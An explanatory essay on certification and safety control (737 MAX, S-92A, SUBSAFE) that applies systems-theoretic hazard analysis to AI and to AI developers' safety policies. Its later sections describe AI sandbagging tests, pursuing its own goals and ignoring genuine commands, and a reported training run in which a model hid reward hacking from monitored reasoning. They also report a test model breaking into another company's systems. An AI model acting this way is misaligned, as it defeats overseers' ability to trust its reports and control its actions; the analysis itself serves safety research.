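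### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, the twelfth new version of a 1967 airliner. Its larger engines affected its stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air. False readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

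The FAA was supposed to control the risk, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees called authorised representatives, who acted on its behalf. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several points at which information failed to get through:

- In 2013 an authorised representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training.
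- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about faulty sensor data and repeated activation, but did not pass them to the FAA.
- A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not have to report the test to the FAA, and didn't.

Pilots lacked information too, since most did not know that MCAS existed. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them which switches would cut power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not learn what had worked.

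The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance did not adequately address new technology in an existing model. The office made 14 recommendations and lists two as still open. One of the two is to update the Changed Product Rule, which governs how far a modified aircraft has to meet current standards.

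The House committee attributed the FAA's weak oversight to "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. It described cases in which FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 per cent of respondents believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much certification to industry.

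Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But other investigators found similar problems. The inspector general concluded that the delegation programme did not ensure enough independence. The Senate Commerce Committee, under a Republican chairman, found that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions during the aircraft's recertification.

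Delegation is an understandable response to the shortage of expertise, because the people who know most about a new aircraft usually work for its maker. But it left the regulator relying on Boeing, the company under inspection, for feedback. A prescriptive rule would have the same weakness if the company's own staff checked compliance.

### The Sikorsky S-92A

The S-92A is a large helicopter that carries up to 19 passengers, often to oil platforms. American certification rules require a helicopter of its size to be able to land safely or keep flying if an engine fails. Sikorsky has shown that it can do this from runways and helipads on the ground. The FAA has not certified it for raised helidecks, though about 70 per cent of S-92As work in that market.

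Operators fly there under exemptions. One operator, PHI, asked for permission to fly with "limited exposure" to engine failure during take-off and landing, meaning a short period in which the helicopter cannot safely continue flying if an engine fails, according to the FAA's *Petition for Exemption; Summary of Petition Received* (2011). PHI made a similar request in a later *Petition for Exemption* (2016).

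The main reason is weight. Veras Neto and de Andrade (2022), in *Comparison between Performance Requirements for Certification and Performance Requirements for Operation*, calculate that on a 30 °C day at sea level, an S-92A must be 1,300 kilograms lighter to meet the engine-failure standard at a ground helipad than at a runway. If each passenger weighs 100 kilograms with luggage, that is the weight of 13 of the 19 passengers.

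The FAA first made an exception of this kind in 1973, when it let helicopters flying over water near platforms pass briefly through an otherwise prohibited combination of height and speed. In 1980 it proposed requiring the highest engine-failure standard for every helicopter designed to carry 10 or more passengers. In 1983, after pressure from manufacturers and high estimates of the cost, it relaxed the proposal for helicopters of up to 20,000 pounds.

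European regulators allowed exposure in 1999, for up to nine seconds in each take-off or landing. They assumed that each engine would fail about once in 100,000 flying hours. For a helicopter with two engines, the chance of a failure during those nine seconds is:

*2 × (9 ÷ 3,600) × (1 ÷ 100,000) = 5 in 100 million*

This matches the safety target they set. A regulator could reasonably accept such a small risk, but only if the assumption about engines is right.

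*Application of causal analysis based on systems theory (CAST) to regulatory decision-making* (Veras Neto, Rose and Thomas, 2025) gives reasons to doubt the figures for the S-92A. Sikorsky's published rate of engine shutdowns in flight was 0.6 per 100,000 hours, but the rate in some countries with established offshore operations was more than twice that. If these rates are per engine and any shutdown would matter, the higher rate raises the risk over nine seconds from 3 in 100 million to more than 6 in 100 million, above the European target. Veras Neto and colleagues recommend regular audits of any figure that a certification depends on.

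They also asked more than 50 S-92A pilots whether their helicopter was certified or approved for raised helidecks, and all of them said yes. The flight manual's helideck procedures are in a part that the FAA has not certified, but nothing there makes this clear. The manual also treats a "safe forced landing" as the worst outcome of an engine failure, whereas international and European regulators classify exposure as hazardous or catastrophic.

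The FAA's training guidance has a similar gap. The agency often requires appropriate training when it grants an exemption, but its official training report for the S-92A does not say what that training should include for engine failures at helidecks. Both the people who grant exemptions and the operators therefore have little guidance.

The study is a forecast of how an accident could happen. According to MIT's summary, the accident is hypothetical but closely based on a real incident in which an engine failed during a hover over a runway. In that incident, the crew landed safely.

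The FAA proposed revising the manual to clarify the limits for the helicopter's two certification categories. It withdrew the proposal after deciding that flying in the less demanding category with 10 or more passenger seats was inconsistent with its rules but "not an unsafe condition". That judgement about risk may be defensible, but withdrawing the proposal left pilots with a manual they could easily misread.

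Technology has meanwhile weakened the case for the exemptions. The figures that Veras Neto and de Andrade collected show how much weight several helicopters give up to meet the engine-failure standard at a ground helipad instead of a runway, and whether they have certification for raised helidecks:

| Helicopter | Weight given up at a ground helipad | Certification for raised helidecks |
|---|---|---|
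| Airbus H225 | 1,550 kg | No |
| Sikorsky S-92A | 1,300 kg | No |
| Leonardo AW189 | 442 kg | Yes |
| Leonardo AW139 | 370 kg | Yes |
| Sikorsky S-76D | 257 kg | No |
| Airbus H175 | 200 kg | Yes |

Rules that lag behind technology can therefore be too lenient as well as too strict, when an exception remains in force after the technical limits that justified it are gone. The H225 and S-92A are the heaviest helicopters in the group, so replacing them could mean more flights. But operators have little reason to pay for the change while the exemptions continue. AIAA's *Sikorsky Support Extends S-92 Offshore Service Life Into the 2030s* (2026) reports an industry forecast that the expected wave of S-92 retirements from offshore work will not come until the 2030s.

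### SUBSAFE

Leveson's example of long-term success is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. The Navy created it after USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people on board. Investigators thought that a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, and that the crew could not empty the ballast tanks quickly enough to surface.

SUBSAFE is meant only to keep the hull watertight and make sure that the submarine can recover from flooding. Leveson explains in *Engineering a Safer World* that other programmes handle other dangers, such as reactor accidents. Within that area SUBSAFE is strict. The Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts about its design, materials, construction and testing that someone else can verify. An experienced welder's opinion that a joint is sound is not enough. Later work on a certified part requires new evidence.

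The Navy also divides authority among three groups. Programme managers control the budget and schedule, an independent technical authority decides which designs are acceptable, and a safety and quality group checks compliance. Managers can choose only among the designs that the technical authority has accepted. Auditors inspect both the submarines and the organisations that build and maintain them, and staff take yearly training that covers the loss of the *Thresher*.

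Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. In the more than 60 years since, it has lost one at sea, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Submarines also changed in many other ways, so SUBSAFE can't account for the whole improvement.

SUBSAFE counts against Rasmussen's idea that a separate safety organisation becomes obsolete. The technical authority is useful because it doesn't have to meet the programme manager's budget. But the Navy has advantages that most regulators lack. It is the customer as well as the regulator, it owns the submarines for decades, and its contractors can't take a rejected design to another navy with looser rules. The programme shows that strict control can last when designs change slowly, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that changes every year.

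### What certification can establish

Leveson and Thomas argued in 2023 that much of today's safety certification rests on outdated assumptions. Its main methods are 40 to 60 years old and date from a time when engineers expected broken parts to cause accidents. Developers estimate how likely each part is to fail, then add backups or monitoring until the calculated risk is acceptable. Software has no failure rate to put into this calculation, and it connects parts that the calculation treats as independent.

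Regulators have often responded by asking developers to program more carefully and to show that their code follows programming standards and meets its written requirements. Leveson and Thomas think this misses the most important problem, which is that the requirements themselves may be unsafe, as they were for the Mars Polar Lander. A mathematical proof that a program matches its specification doesn't show that the specification is safe either.

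They also say certification should follow Leveson's advice to start safety analysis early and record its assumptions. A company that submits a finished design for approval has a strong incentive to look for small patches it can defend as safe enough.

The 737 MAX case supports only some of this. Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots would react is the kind that Leveson and Thomas want developers to record and check. But Boeing also had a good requirement that nobody enforced. Its design guidelines said that MCAS should not have "any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane", and the House committee found that MCAS violated them.

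Airline safety improved greatly while older certification methods were in use. In *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, Rushby (2011) considered the evidence that the existing guidelines for aircraft software were effective and possible reasons why, but he expected new difficulties as aircraft systems became more interconnected. His criticism is narrower than Leveson and Thomas's and easier to reconcile with the safety record. Leveson and Thomas also offer mostly directions for research, so a regulator could not simply replace its current process with their proposals.

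### Capture, obsolescence and exemptions

Critics of flexible rules say that they make capture more likely, because a company that interprets an objective can choose the cheapest interpretation. The 737 MAX is a good reason to worry about this, but the S-92A shows that industry can also weaken a detailed rule. Veras Neto and de Andrade report that European manufacturers used cost-benefit analysis to persuade regulators to keep allowing exposure, arguing that the savings outweighed the added risk.

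Strict rules have drawbacks. In a thesis on Australian aviation regulation, Park argues that regulators write rules to protect themselves from liability, and that the resulting over-regulation undermines safety. A strict rule can also be impractical to enforce. A new European regulation removed an earlier allowance for helicopters, which would have stopped normal landings on offshore platforms after 28 October 2014. The UK Civil Aviation Authority used an exemption to let the landings continue while European regulators worked on an amendment.

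Regulators could make a sensible compromise by setting a few strict limits and leaving the methods flexible. SUBSAFE does something like this by confining its strictest demands to flooding. For airliners, regulators could require that no single faulty sensor can cause a crash and let engineers decide how to meet that requirement. They would have to choose the limits carefully, because a narrow rule leaves other hazards uncovered.

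Regulators also need to see any unfavourable test results before they approve a design. The House committee argued for a duty to disclose tests like the one in which a pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS. Disclosure would not be enough if the FAA lacked people who could see why that delay mattered, or if its managers could overrule them to please the manufacturer. The manufacturer's employees can still explain the design and run the tests, but the person who accepts the evidence should not depend on the manufacturer for a job.

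A change in the technology should prompt a new review of the system around it. MCAS was added to an established aircraft, and the FAA's process was poorly suited to judging the effects of such an addition. But reviewing every change in full would bring back the long delays that Rasmussen described, so regulators could reserve full reviews for changes that give software new authority over a hazardous process or alter an assumption in the safety analysis.

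The review also has to continue after approval. The FAA, Boeing and the inspector general were already finding problems with the delegation programme while the FAA was certifying the 737 MAX (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Somebody needed the authority and the duty to act on those findings while the certification was still under way.

Exemptions let regulators respond faster than they can rewrite a rule, but they easily become permanent. Europe planned to end exposure at helidecks on 31 December 2009, but dropped the deadline in 2007. British regulators have also extended a deadline for better terrain-warning equipment on some S-92As. The equipment became compulsory in January 2025, but Sikorsky and the operators could not install it in time. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Sikorsky S92A Helicopter Offshore Operations* describes an exemption that set October 2026 as the date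 for full compliance. A later exemption from the authority moved the date to June 2027.

Grounding the helicopters might have been worse, since people on oil platforms need transport. But an expiry date has little effect if the regulator extends it whenever a company is late. Before renewing an exemption for helideck landings, a regulator could require current engine-shutdown rates from each country, compare them with the rate originally assumed, and publish the result. Operators whose engines were failing twice as often as expected would then have to carry less weight, shorten the exposure or use another helicopter.

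## Applying control analysis to AI systems

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed even though their MCAS software responded to its sensor readings as designed. Some researchers think AI safety work overlooks this kind of danger because it focuses on the software and neglects what surrounds it.

### The model and everything around it

An AI model's behaviour comes from training on data, not from rules written out by programmers. Developers measure a model with benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) and use alignment training to bring its behaviour closer to what they want. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that both methods address the model, which is one component, whereas safety is a property of the whole system. (AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another.) They define the system to include the data and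 filters, the people who use the model, the company's review process, and the laws and commercial pressures that act on the company.

Kroll and colleagues accept that a safe system needs good components, but object when companies treat good test results as proof of safety. One American healthcare model was used to choose patients for extra care, with the cost of their treatment as the measure of how ill they were. Less money is spent on Black patients than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Testing how well it predicted costs would not have revealed this, but comparing its scores with how ill the patients were would have. A component test can therefore reveal a wider problem if the testers know what to look for.

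The people around a model can also get the blame for its failures. In 2018 a self-driving Uber failed to recognise a person with a bicycle and killed her. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. But people who supervise automation tend to become complacent and lose track of what it is doing, so the driver was a weak backup from the start. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame, as the DC-10's baggage handler did.

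Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has been applying Leveson's ideas to AI for several years. Kroll and colleagues draw on his argument that many AI safety techniques actually improve how well a model works, and leave front-line developers or customers responsible for safety. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon add in *From Silos to Systems* (2024) that checking parts separately misses what happens when developers combine them. For example, an algorithm that passes a fairness test may still do harm when developers pair it with harmful training data.

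Kroll and colleagues also ask what use a failed test is if a company's leaders release the product anyway. One of their warning signs is a safety review that has no power to stop a launch.

### An invented example: releasing an update

To see how control analysis applies to such a launch, suppose a company runs an AI assistant that answers questions about common medicines. The company's engineers have trained a new version, and a release manager decides whether to put it into service.

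The loss is an injury to someone who takes a medicine. The hazard is that the assistant recommends a dangerous dose. The release manager is the controller, and the controlled process is the assistant in use, including the people who act on its answers. The manager can release the update to everyone, try it on a small share of users, or withdraw it. Feedback comes from tests before the release, and from complaints and conversation records afterwards.

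| Type of unsafe control action | Example in the release of an update |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | The manager does not release an update that would correct dangerous advice in the current version |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The manager releases an update that recommends doses in spoonfuls without asking how strong the medicine is |
| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The manager releases an update before engineers have adapted the safety filter to it |
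| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The manager ends a trial before enough users have asked about children's doses to reveal a problem |

The first row is easy to overlook because a company may see holding back a release as the safe choice. The second row is the one worth tracing.

Suppose a liquid medicine for children comes in two strengths, with 120 or 240 milligrams in each spoonful. The old version of the assistant gave doses in milligrams and told parents to check the label. Parents found this inconvenient, so the engineers trained the new version to answer in spoonfuls. For a child who needs 240 milligrams, it recommends two spoonfuls, which is right for the weaker medicine. But a parent with the stronger one gives the child 480 milligrams, twice the correct dose.

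Nothing has broken. The model converts the dose correctly for the strength it assumes. The filter blocks any answer above a certain number of milligrams, but this answer doesn't mention milligrams. The parent follows the instructions. An analyst who asked why the manager released the update might find several causes:

- The manager's process model was wrong. The update had scored higher than the old version in tests, so the manager believed it was safer.
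- The tests could not have shown the problem, because every question about a liquid medicine stated its strength.
- The company's rule for releases compared total scores. An update could pass by improving on many harmless questions while getting worse on a few dangerous ones.
- Another team maintained the filter, and nobody told it that the assistant now answered in spoonfuls. This is asynchronous evolution, as with the catalyst at Moerdijk.
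- Customer support received complaints about doses but sent the manager only a monthly total of all complaints.

More training could teach the model to ask about the strength, but the other weaknesses would still be there at the next update. The company would also need to check the filter whenever the form of the answers changed, and send complaints about doses to the manager within hours. This example was invented with its flaw already known, so it shows how STPA organises causes but gives little evidence of whether real analysts would have thought of the two strengths.

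Somebody also has to be able to stop a release. Kroll and colleagues find a useful precedent in site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. A company agrees in advance how much downtime it will accept for a service, such as 0.1 per cent, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once the service has used up that allowance, engineers can delay new features. Executives can often overrule them, but the company makes this deliberately difficult and requires a review afterwards.

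The medicine company could similarly agree to halt further releases after any unexplained dosing error. But site reliability engineering works partly because outages hurt the company running the service. An overdose hurts a customer before it hurts the medicine company, so a regulator might need to hold the company to the agreement.

### STPA on three machine-learning systems

Rismani and colleagues applied STPA to three kinds of real system. The first, in the Netherlands, uses a simple statistical model to warn doctors that a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, in Canada, uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to adjust a diabetic patient's insulin without a person approving each dose. The third generates images that artists use to plan videos.

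The lead author, Rismani, carried out the analyses and checked them with experts and against published research. The available information varied a lot between systems. For the sepsis system it came mainly from a published paper and a meeting with a developer, while the image study included eight interviews and a workshop with 15 people. The team drew nine control diagrams, three for each system, covering stages from data collection to everyday use.

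They found that STPA's steps needed only a few adaptations. The main change was to include a wider range of losses, which for the image generator included losses of creativity and diversity. Leveson's definition of a loss allows this, but an artist's loss of creativity is much harder to identify than a reactor explosion, so it is harder to write an enforceable constraint to prevent it.

The sepsis study identified a more concrete risk in a system that is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect an infection. If the data team trained it on clinical measurements that already reflected doctors' suspicions, it could look accurate in tests and still warn doctors too late to be useful. The researchers also found that who controls whom depends on the hospital. A doctor who may ignore the warning controls its use, but if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, the system partly controls the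 doctor.

Missing feedback between teams was a cause in all three cases. Developers often train a model on data that another group collected earlier for its own reasons, and have no regular way to tell that group about problems.

The study shows that STPA's terms fit these systems, but it doesn't show that STPA finds more than another method would, because nobody analysed the same systems with another method. The people who adapted STPA also judged how well it worked. None of the three systems was an AI agent that carries out tasks on its own. Rismani and colleagues also concede that describing every relationship as control and feedback leaves out some of the ways people work together, such as making decisions jointly.

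Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention two further applications of STPA. Jatho and colleagues used it on a system that monitors prescriptions and on face recognition in criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised hazards in both.

### A Dutch welfare tool

Many Dutch public bodies publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines how much one city's register reveals about the safety of Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide whether people qualify for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that its developers wrote from the law, so it is not a learned model. It is still a useful case because most of the hazards the study found lay outside the software.

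The eight participants were four city employees, two people from a municipal ombudsman's office that handles complaints about the city, and two from civil society organisations. In three-hour workshops, six of them each corrected and added to a map that the researchers had drawn mainly from the register. The researchers then combined the six maps into one and used it for an STPA.

The register emphasised that a caseworker always makes the final decision. A participant pointed out that it did not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and they have to give written reasons if they depart from Avola's recommendation. In one scenario, Avola uses out-of-date personal data, the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law", and the city wrongly refuses someone benefits.

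That person can complain, but the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. Nobody seemed to look for patterns across complaints, so the developers might never learn of a repeated error. The city had assessed the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but the register recorded only that it had done so. The researchers obtained the assessment, in which the city was asked how it measured errors. It answered that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it", though it could not know they were marginal without counting them.

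The ombudsman might then be unable to help, because the assessment mentioned "legal tests" of the software without explaining what they covered. The caseworker, the complaints procedure and the ombudsman all depend on information about errors that the city was not collecting, so they are not independent safeguards.

These hazards could lead to harm, but De Troya and colleagues did not find anyone whom the city had wrongly refused, and the assessment contained no evidence of rights violations. Some of what they learned came from access to internal documents, so a careful reader of those documents might have noticed the same gaps without STPA. They did not interview Avola's developers or people who had applied for benefits.

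The ombudsman's staff added the least to the map. One of them said their work was "more about the human interest", and another noticed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map. A control diagram can show that a complaint does not reach the developers, but it cannot show how well a caseworker listens.

### Sorting the causes of lost control

Other researchers have applied these methods to more capable AI. The *International AI Safety Report* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts the possible causes by where they arise in a simple control loop, in which people operate a system that contains an AI. The table gives an example for each part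 of the loop.

| Part of the control loop | Possible cause of lost control |
|---|---|
| The operators' rules for acting | They will not shut the AI down because their business depends on it |
| The operators' process model | They underestimate the AI because it deliberately did badly in tests |
| The process, which includes the AI | The AI has goals of its own and obeys commands only when they do not interfere |
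| The channels for commands and feedback | The AI ignores a genuine command by treating the operator as an impostor |

Some entries would be familiar to Rasmussen or Leveson, such as operators relaxing a safety rule after a quiet period or relying on a rule that no longer fits the technology. Others arise because an AI can act much faster than the people supervising it, so Barrett and colleagues expect commands with the wrong timing or duration to be especially troublesome.

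Disobeying a command is sometimes safer than obeying it. In one of their scenarios, an AI refuses a command because carrying it out would break a safety constraint, much as a pilot may rightly refuse an instruction from air traffic control.

The list is meant to prompt analysts in STPA's last step. Barrett and colleagues tried it on a fictional intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats, and found that many of the entries applied. They did not test whether the list helps analysts find more causes. They also report that Simon Mylius, in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), found that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss.

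Their loop leaves out some of the hardest cases, including interacting groups of AI agents and systems that improve themselves. It also leaves out the managers and regulators above the operators, although Kroll and colleagues think much of the danger lies at those levels.

### When a model's reports mislead

Leveson's usual complaint is that software meets requirements that are themselves unsafe. Learned models add another difficulty, because nobody can fully specify in advance what they will do. Rismani and colleagues note that developers choose a model's data and design but do not control, and sometimes do not understand, what it learns. Engineers can still write constraints on the results, such as "never recommend a volume without knowing the strength", but they cannot check by reading the model that it will always meet them.

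Developers depend on feedback, some of which comes from the model itself. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, where a model earns a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. This reasoning becomes less reliable as feedback if training also rewards or penalizes what the model writes there.

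Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results of one such training run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms connected with hacking became 61 per cent less common in the model's reasoning, so anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

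Suppose the model used 100 shortcuts at the start of training and 126 at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end. Someone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen a fall of about 10 per cent, while the true number rose by 26 per cent.

A model under this kind of pressure can stop taking shortcuts or stop mentioning them, and the training rewards either. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate, which suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any model Google released, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

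The valve indicator at Three Mile Island worked as designed, but the design was misleading from the start. In Google's run, the feedback became more misleading as training went on. Analysts can handle this in STPA by including the training process in the control structure and asking how each command might affect each source of feedback. The practical constraint would be that training must not reward or penalise what the model writes in its reasoning.

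Google could detect the problem because it had a second source of feedback, the solutions themselves. Developers need a similar second source wherever they rely on a model's reasoning. Code, which they can inspect and run, is easier to check than advice whose effects may not appear for years.

A source of feedback can also be weak without anyone knowing. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, is unusually good at controlling what appears in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because no test for this ability existed yet. A company that had recorded "the written reasoning is hard to fake" as a safety assumption would at least have known to recheck it once the test appeared.

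### What testing can establish

A company could instead ignore what a model writes and test what it does. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why such testing cannot give high confidence for the most dangerous uses. If the only thing known about a system is that it has run for a given number of hours without failing, it has only about a 50 per cent chance of running that long again without failing.

The figure follows from a simple formula if every possible failure rate seemed equally likely before the test. After *n* hours without a failure, the chance of another *m* hours without one is:

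*n ÷ (n + m)*

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is one half. A 99 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000 hours would require 99,000 hours of testing.

Airliners are supposed to have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing even a 50 per cent chance that an airliner meets that standard would take a billion hours of testing, or about 115,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take more than a century.

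Cars are an easier case. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the current American rate. At 30 miles an hour, a billion miles takes about 33 million hours, which 1,000 cars driving day and night could cover in about four years. But the result applies to future driving only if the future resembles the test. If the company updates the software every month, most of those miles will have been driven by versions it has since replaced.

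Aircraft makers get around the limits of testing by also examining the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults can predict about ten times as many hours of safe operation from a successful test. They can then put a few aircraft into service and use each year's experience to justify the next. Engineers can't gain that confidence in a learned model because its inner workings are too opaque, so they can't make the longer prediction either.

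Testing is still useful for smaller risks. A company can reasonably try to show that its medicine assistant gives dangerous advice less than once in 1,000 answers, if the test questions match what real users ask. Whether that rate is low enough depends on how many people use the assistant. At a million questions a day, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean 1,000 dangerous answers.

For higher confidence, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trusting the model as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler systems that check what it does. In the invented example, an ordinary program could hold back any answer that gives a dose in spoonfuls until the user had entered the medicine's strength. Engineers could examine that program completely without understanding the model.

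Such guards are harder to build when the check itself needs AI. A program that stops a self-driving car from hitting other cars needs their positions, and detecting them takes another learned model. That model may have the same blind spots as the first, like the two physicists at the busy cancer clinic. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making the layers as different as possible and placing conventional software at the end of the chain. That helps, but a simple guard can enforce only limits that somebody has thought of. The company's original filter was a guard of this kind, and it failed because its designers had thought only of milligrams.

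### Whether a model can be a hazard in itself

Kroll and colleagues reject questions about risk "from AI" as a disaster in itself, or from inventions that do not yet exist, especially when those questions distract from how harm arises in real systems. They think that treating AI as too new for established safety methods leads people to ignore decades of research on accidents.

Other researchers locate more of the danger in the model. Barrett and colleagues summarise a body of work that traces loss of control to dangerous capabilities and often proposes limiting them. Like Kroll and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the more immediate hazards to come from AI inside other systems. They recommend STPA for finding wider causes, but they also consider current models unreliable enough to be a significant source of component failure.

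Leveson's definition of a hazard doesn't settle the matter. At Bhopal, the chemical MIC killed people only because water got into the tank, the defences were broken and there were houses nearby, so the whole system caused the disaster. But the amount of MIC in the tank also mattered a great deal, and a plant that used a harmless substance would have needed far fewer controls. Similarly, a model that can break into computer networks can do nothing without access to a computer, but its ability determines how much the company has to control and how bad a lapse could be.

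Kroll and colleagues themselves say that removing a hazard from the design is better than controlling it. For AI, that could mean not training a model to do certain things, or not building the model. Their refusal to consider hypothetical inventions also fits poorly with STPA, because Leveson says one of the method's main advantages is that analysts can use it before a detailed design exists.

The comparison with MIC is limited because a model, unlike a chemical, can adapt to the gauges that operators are watching. This supports the people who worry about the model. Google's run shows that training pressure can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Barrett and colleagues answer that STPA already deals with people, who can also deceive those in charge of them, but they admit that an AI may differ from a person in its speed and in how widely it could deceive.

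However, a Google training process caused the change in that run, and that process is part of the system Kroll and colleagues want to examine. The result therefore partly supports both views. Incident records could provide a better test. If companies reported which model was involved in each incident and how they were using it, researchers could compare the same model in different settings, and different models in the same setting. Large differences between settings would support Kroll and colleagues, while problems that recurred with the same model across settings would suggest that the model was the main source of danger.

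That comparison would come too late if a model's first serious failure were irreversible. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their approach would work for an AI far more capable than people. They suggest that drawing the control structure could still be useful, because it might show designers that they cannot adequately control the system and should not build it.

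## Whether AI developers are drifting toward failure

Designers who conclude they can't control an AI system still have to persuade their company not to build it. Barkett and colleagues think the leading AI companies are poorly placed to act on that advice. They argue these companies are prone to drift toward failure however capable AI becomes, even if everyone means well. A company could complete all its safety checks and still drift, because the pressures that cause drift also affect the people doing the checks.

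### The four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues take four mechanisms from research on earlier disasters and illustrate them with the *Challenger* launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX. They then look for each mechanism in AI development.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies compete with one another, as do the United States and China, so a test that might delay a release is unwelcome. Barkett and colleagues say that people who want to release a product should have to prove it safe, but that people who urge caution now have to prove it dangerous. However, three of the four works they cite for this appeared between 2014 and 2018, before chatbots like ChatGPT reached the public. Those works can explain why a race might shift the burden of proof, but they can't show that it has shifted inside any company.

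Good test results and uneventful releases can give AI developers false assurance. Each model that does no great harm makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next one. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. This underestimate is the best evidence of false assurance, though it may have had causes other than the good behaviour of earlier models.

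Vaughan uses "structural secrecy" to describe how an ordinary division of labour keeps information from the people who need it, without anybody deliberately hiding it. A safety team might find a problem that never reaches the managers deciding on a release. Barkett and colleagues point to safety researchers who resigned and complained publicly that their employers put products first. These accounts are first-hand, but they leave out researchers who were satisfied with their company's approach to safety and so had no reason to resign over it.

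The fourth mechanism is the weakening of independent oversight. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed, much as Boeing's employees checked the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf. But no AI regulator had powers to lose comparable to those the FAA once used and then gave away. Barkett and colleagues themselves call AI governance "embryonic". On paper, outside oversight has grown, since California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers models subject to European law.

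Barkett and colleagues recommend several remedies:

- Safety staff should be able to halt a release, and should not report to the managers responsible for release dates.
- Managers should answer safety objections in writing.
- Before a release, staff should imagine that it has gone badly wrong and work out which decisions could have led there.
- Outside evaluators should publish their findings in full, as the NTSB does, and should not depend on AI companies for money or access.
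- Staff should be able to report incidents anonymously and without blame.
- A company should release a model in stages and advance only on new evidence that it is safe.

Most of these would be sensible even if no company were drifting, so the case for them doesn't depend on the theory.

### What Anthropic changed

Barkett and colleagues suggest testing their theory on the revision histories of the companies' safety policies, but don't do so themselves. If deviance is becoming normal, they expect the policies' language to become more permissive and clauses about competitors to become more entrenched. If the companies are learning, they expect the thresholds for dangerous capabilities to become better qualified or stronger.

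Anthropic's policy is the easiest to check, because Anthropic (2026) lists every version with notes on what changed. The first version, from September 2023, defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The table shows some of the main changes since then.

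| Version | What Anthropic loosened | What Anthropic tightened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Tests every six months instead of every three | A new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
| 2.1, March 2025 | | A new threshold for AI that helps states develop weapons such as biological ones |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No unilateral commitment to pause | Published risk reports every three to six months, with outside review required in some cases |
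| 3.2, April 2026 | | A trust separate from management can request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |

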